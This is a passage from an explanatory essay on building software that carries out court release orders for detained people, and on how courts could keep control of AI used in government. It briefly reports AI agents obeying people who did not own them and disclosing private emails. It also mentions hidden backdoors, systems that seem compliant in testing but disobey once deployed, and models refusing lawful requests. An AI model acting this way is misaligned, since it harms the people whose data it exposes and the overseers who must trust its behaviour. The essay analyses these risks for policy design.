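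The software must first verify that the order is genuine, because a forged one could free a dangerous prisoner. Current AI agents are poor at this. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people asked AI agents they did not own to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents did most of what was asked, disclosed 124 email records and refused only requests that looked obviously suspicious. Verification should therefore not depend on an AI model's impression of a message. The court could attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the court's secret key can produce and that ordinary software can verify.

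A signature would not protect Adams or the public if someone stole the key or if the court signed a mistake. Lawfare reports that two federal judges acknowledged their staffs had used AI to draft orders containing fabricated material. One judge indicated that motions to dismiss had been denied when they had been granted. Software that acted immediately on that statement would do the opposite of what the judge had decided.

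Even if the order is genuine, the government may have obtained a stay, which suspends an order during an appeal, so the software should check the higher courts' dockets when the order arrives and again at noon on Friday. The designers must decide in advance whether the door opens if the connection fails at noon. Opening it seems right, because the order binds until a court suspends it, but if a stay arrives at 12:05, Adams will already be gone.

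Two courts may also give conflicting orders, as a state court and a federal court did in Little Rock. Software could follow a rule that federal orders prevail over state ones, but it should not choose between two federal trial judges of equal rank. It would have to alert both judges and wait. An official who wanted to keep Adams could exploit this delay by seeking a conflicting order from a second judge.

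Next, the software has to find the right man. If it searched by name, it could free a different man named Adams, or fail to find this one because a clerk had typed "Addams". The order should include an identification number, and the software should check it against the fingerprints taken on arrival. A face match alone should not be enough, as the arrest of Nain Vasquez Gonzalez showed.

Before unlocking anything, the software would look for another lawful ground for holding Adams, such as a criminal charge. The order is probably easiest to defeat at this step, because an official can enter a new ground at 11:55. Old data, such as the dropped charges Nichole Black relied on in Colorado, can do the same harm by accident. The designers could require the software to confirm each ground in a court's own records and send it to the judge before the deadline.

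Ordinary software could carry out a judge's one-sentence order to release a named person from custody by a set time, without any AI model. Other orders are less precise. A judge may require a hearing "within a reasonable time", or tell the government to help someone return to the country, and a model would have to interpret those words. The model could ask the judge what they mean, but government lawyers might welcome the questions as a way to delay compliance. A better rule would be to carry out the clear part of an order on time and ask only about the rest.

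Obeying even a clear release order can take more than unlocking a cell. The man whom ICE released in Texas instead of Minnesota needed a flight. At Burke's center, a guard could shut the outer gate by hand after the software had opened the cell.

Preventing a rearrest is harder than releasing a prisoner. The software could mark Adams's file so that officers who looked him up would see the judge's order. It could block any arrest on the grounds the judge had rejected, but it should still allow arrests on new grounds, such as a later crime. It could require an officer who claimed a new ground to enter facts dated after the release and send a copy to the judge. These safeguards could still fail, because border officers or local police might have an older copy of the file, and an agent can arrest a man without consulting any computer.

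Last, the software would log when the order arrived, who read it, who changed a rule and when each door opened. It would have to send each entry to the court as it was written, because a log kept only in the detention center would be useless to the judge, as one kept inside Fort McHenry would have been to Taney. The judge would also need to know the log's limits, for example that a record of a door opening at 11:58 does not prove that Adams walked through it.

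Automatic compliance therefore looks feasible for orders as simple as this one. The system would be mostly ordinary software with a few fixed rules, and a person would handle conflicts and uncertain identities. It would be much less ambitious than a system that follows the law in general, and much easier to check.

### Who could switch it off

An official who wanted to prevent Adams's release could try to have the release rule suspended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve administrators can suspend it, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing to do so unlawfully. If any one of them can act alone, a leader who asks all twelve has a 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent, chance of finding one who will. The chance falls to about 34 percent if two administrators must act together, and to about 11 percent if three must.

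If suspending the rule instead takes one administrator and one officer of the court, who is as likely to cooperate as any of the administrators, the chance that both cooperate is 0.72 × 0.1, or about 7 percent. That is lower than with three administrators, and the real advantage is larger, because a leader can replace administrators until he finds willing ones but cannot replace the court's officer. Forethought suggests requiring approval by several people for military AI, and the same requirement would suit a prison. But giving a court officer partial control over the executive's prisons raises the separation-of-powers objection that the MARSHALS bill also faces. It could also be dangerous if the software failed at night and the officer could not be reached.

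A leader might get around the rule without changing it. One administrator could cut the connection to the court's docket or rewrite an AI model's instructions. A few people could replace a model that refused the leader's orders with one that followed them. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter also worry about backdoors, hidden commands that would make a system break the law under certain conditions. As a safeguard, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest computer chips that would run only AI agents certified as law-following, though they present this as an idea for engineers to develop.

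The leader could also turn the software off and go back to paper files and human guards. He would then depend on Burke, the clerk and the officer with the key, each of whom could refuse.

### Other ways to keep a court in control

Some proposals do not require a machine that understands the law. An agency could have a named official sign a statement that it had carried out each order, or explain under oath why it had not. Such a statement would have helped Judge Kelly, who held two cabinet members in contempt over an arrest they may have known nothing about. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask when keeping a person in the process makes someone accountable. The answer depends on whether the person who signs can change the result. A clerk in Washington who signs 500 statements a day but has no power to carry out the orders is a scapegoat. The signer would also have little to fear if judges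 kept punishing contempt as rarely as they have.

Logs help a judge find out what happened without proof of anyone's intent. Forethought would require agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and classify the logs as federal records. It would also have systems automatically flag suspicious conduct to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or the kind of court that reviews secret surveillance requests. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would be better able to examine AI in national security. Suppliers often cannot do this themselves because government contracts forbid them to keep any data.

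Forethought expects AI systems to be easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning as they work, but Hernandez Delgado's warning about omitted steps applies to that reasoning. A judge could rely on the record that a door stayed locked, but she should be much more cautious about an AI model's explanation of why.

Forethought recommends that militaries use several independent AI suppliers. This could help with court orders too, because an agency could give the same order to two suppliers' systems and send it to a person if they disagreed. This would catch some misreadings, but not a bad instruction given to both systems.

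Procurement conditions could make any of these measures compulsory. Congress could refuse to fund a system that had not passed a test. O'Keefe and colleagues would require government AI agents to reach a minimum score for following the law before deployment, which they compare to the rules that keep convicted felons out of the FBI. Courts could also treat directives issued by AI henchmen as void, much as they set aside other unlawful agency actions.

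A system could appear compliant during testing and then disobey court orders in use, so a condition based on a test score would require the government to keep testing after deployment. Requiring software to send its door logs to the court is less ambitious, but it would be the better place to start because an inspector can verify compliance in an afternoon. Under either condition, Congress would have to notice violations and withhold money, because the agency that broke the condition would belong to the branch that was supposed to enforce it.

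### Objections

Presidents may object that they were elected and the software was not. The president can interpret the law for the whole executive branch, usually through the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require systems that reject such an interpretation. The objection is strong where no court has ruled, because the system would be overruling an elected official based on a prediction. It is weak for Adams, because even Edwin Meese, who denied that Supreme Court rulings bind everyone, accepted that they bind the parties to the case.

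Judges also make mistakes, and automatic compliance would carry out a bad order immediately. Officials must obey mistaken orders too, but they have usually had some time to call a lawyer first. Setting a deadline, such as noon on Friday, preserves that time. The larger danger is that one trial judge could change how every government system interprets a law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Congress already has three-judge panels hear certain election cases.

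Systems built to refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* reports a study of how AI models respond when users ask for help getting around rules, only some of which deserve to be followed. It concludes that models need judgment about rules as well as "fastidious rule-following". Without that judgment, an armed system at Little Rock that stood down whenever lawyers disagreed might have taken the segregationists' legal objections as a reason to leave the nine students to the mob. A narrow rule requiring it to carry out court orders would have put it on the students' side.

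Defense officials can fairly say that legal checks take time and that foreign rivals may not use them. Forethought concedes that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition, and it prefers safeguards that cause little delay. An enemy could also try to disable a weapon by forging a court order. These are good reasons to keep automatic compliance off the battlefield, but they have little bearing on a detention center, where nobody's safety depends on deciding in milliseconds whether Adams can go home.

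### What had become binding

The rules that Forethought found in force in 2026 did not deal with courts. An executive order required AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A Defense Department directive governed autonomous weapons, but the department could rescind it at any time. Nothing specifically regulated general-purpose AI in the military. Forethought listed law-following AI, mandatory logs and outside audits as proposals still to be developed or adopted. It thought the defense and intelligence bills were the most likely route into law, because Congress has to pass them every year.

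Contracts had done no more to require obedience to courts. According to Forethought, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon drew Congress's attention to AI in weapons and surveillance. But Anthropic's restrictions did not require its software to carry out a judge's order.
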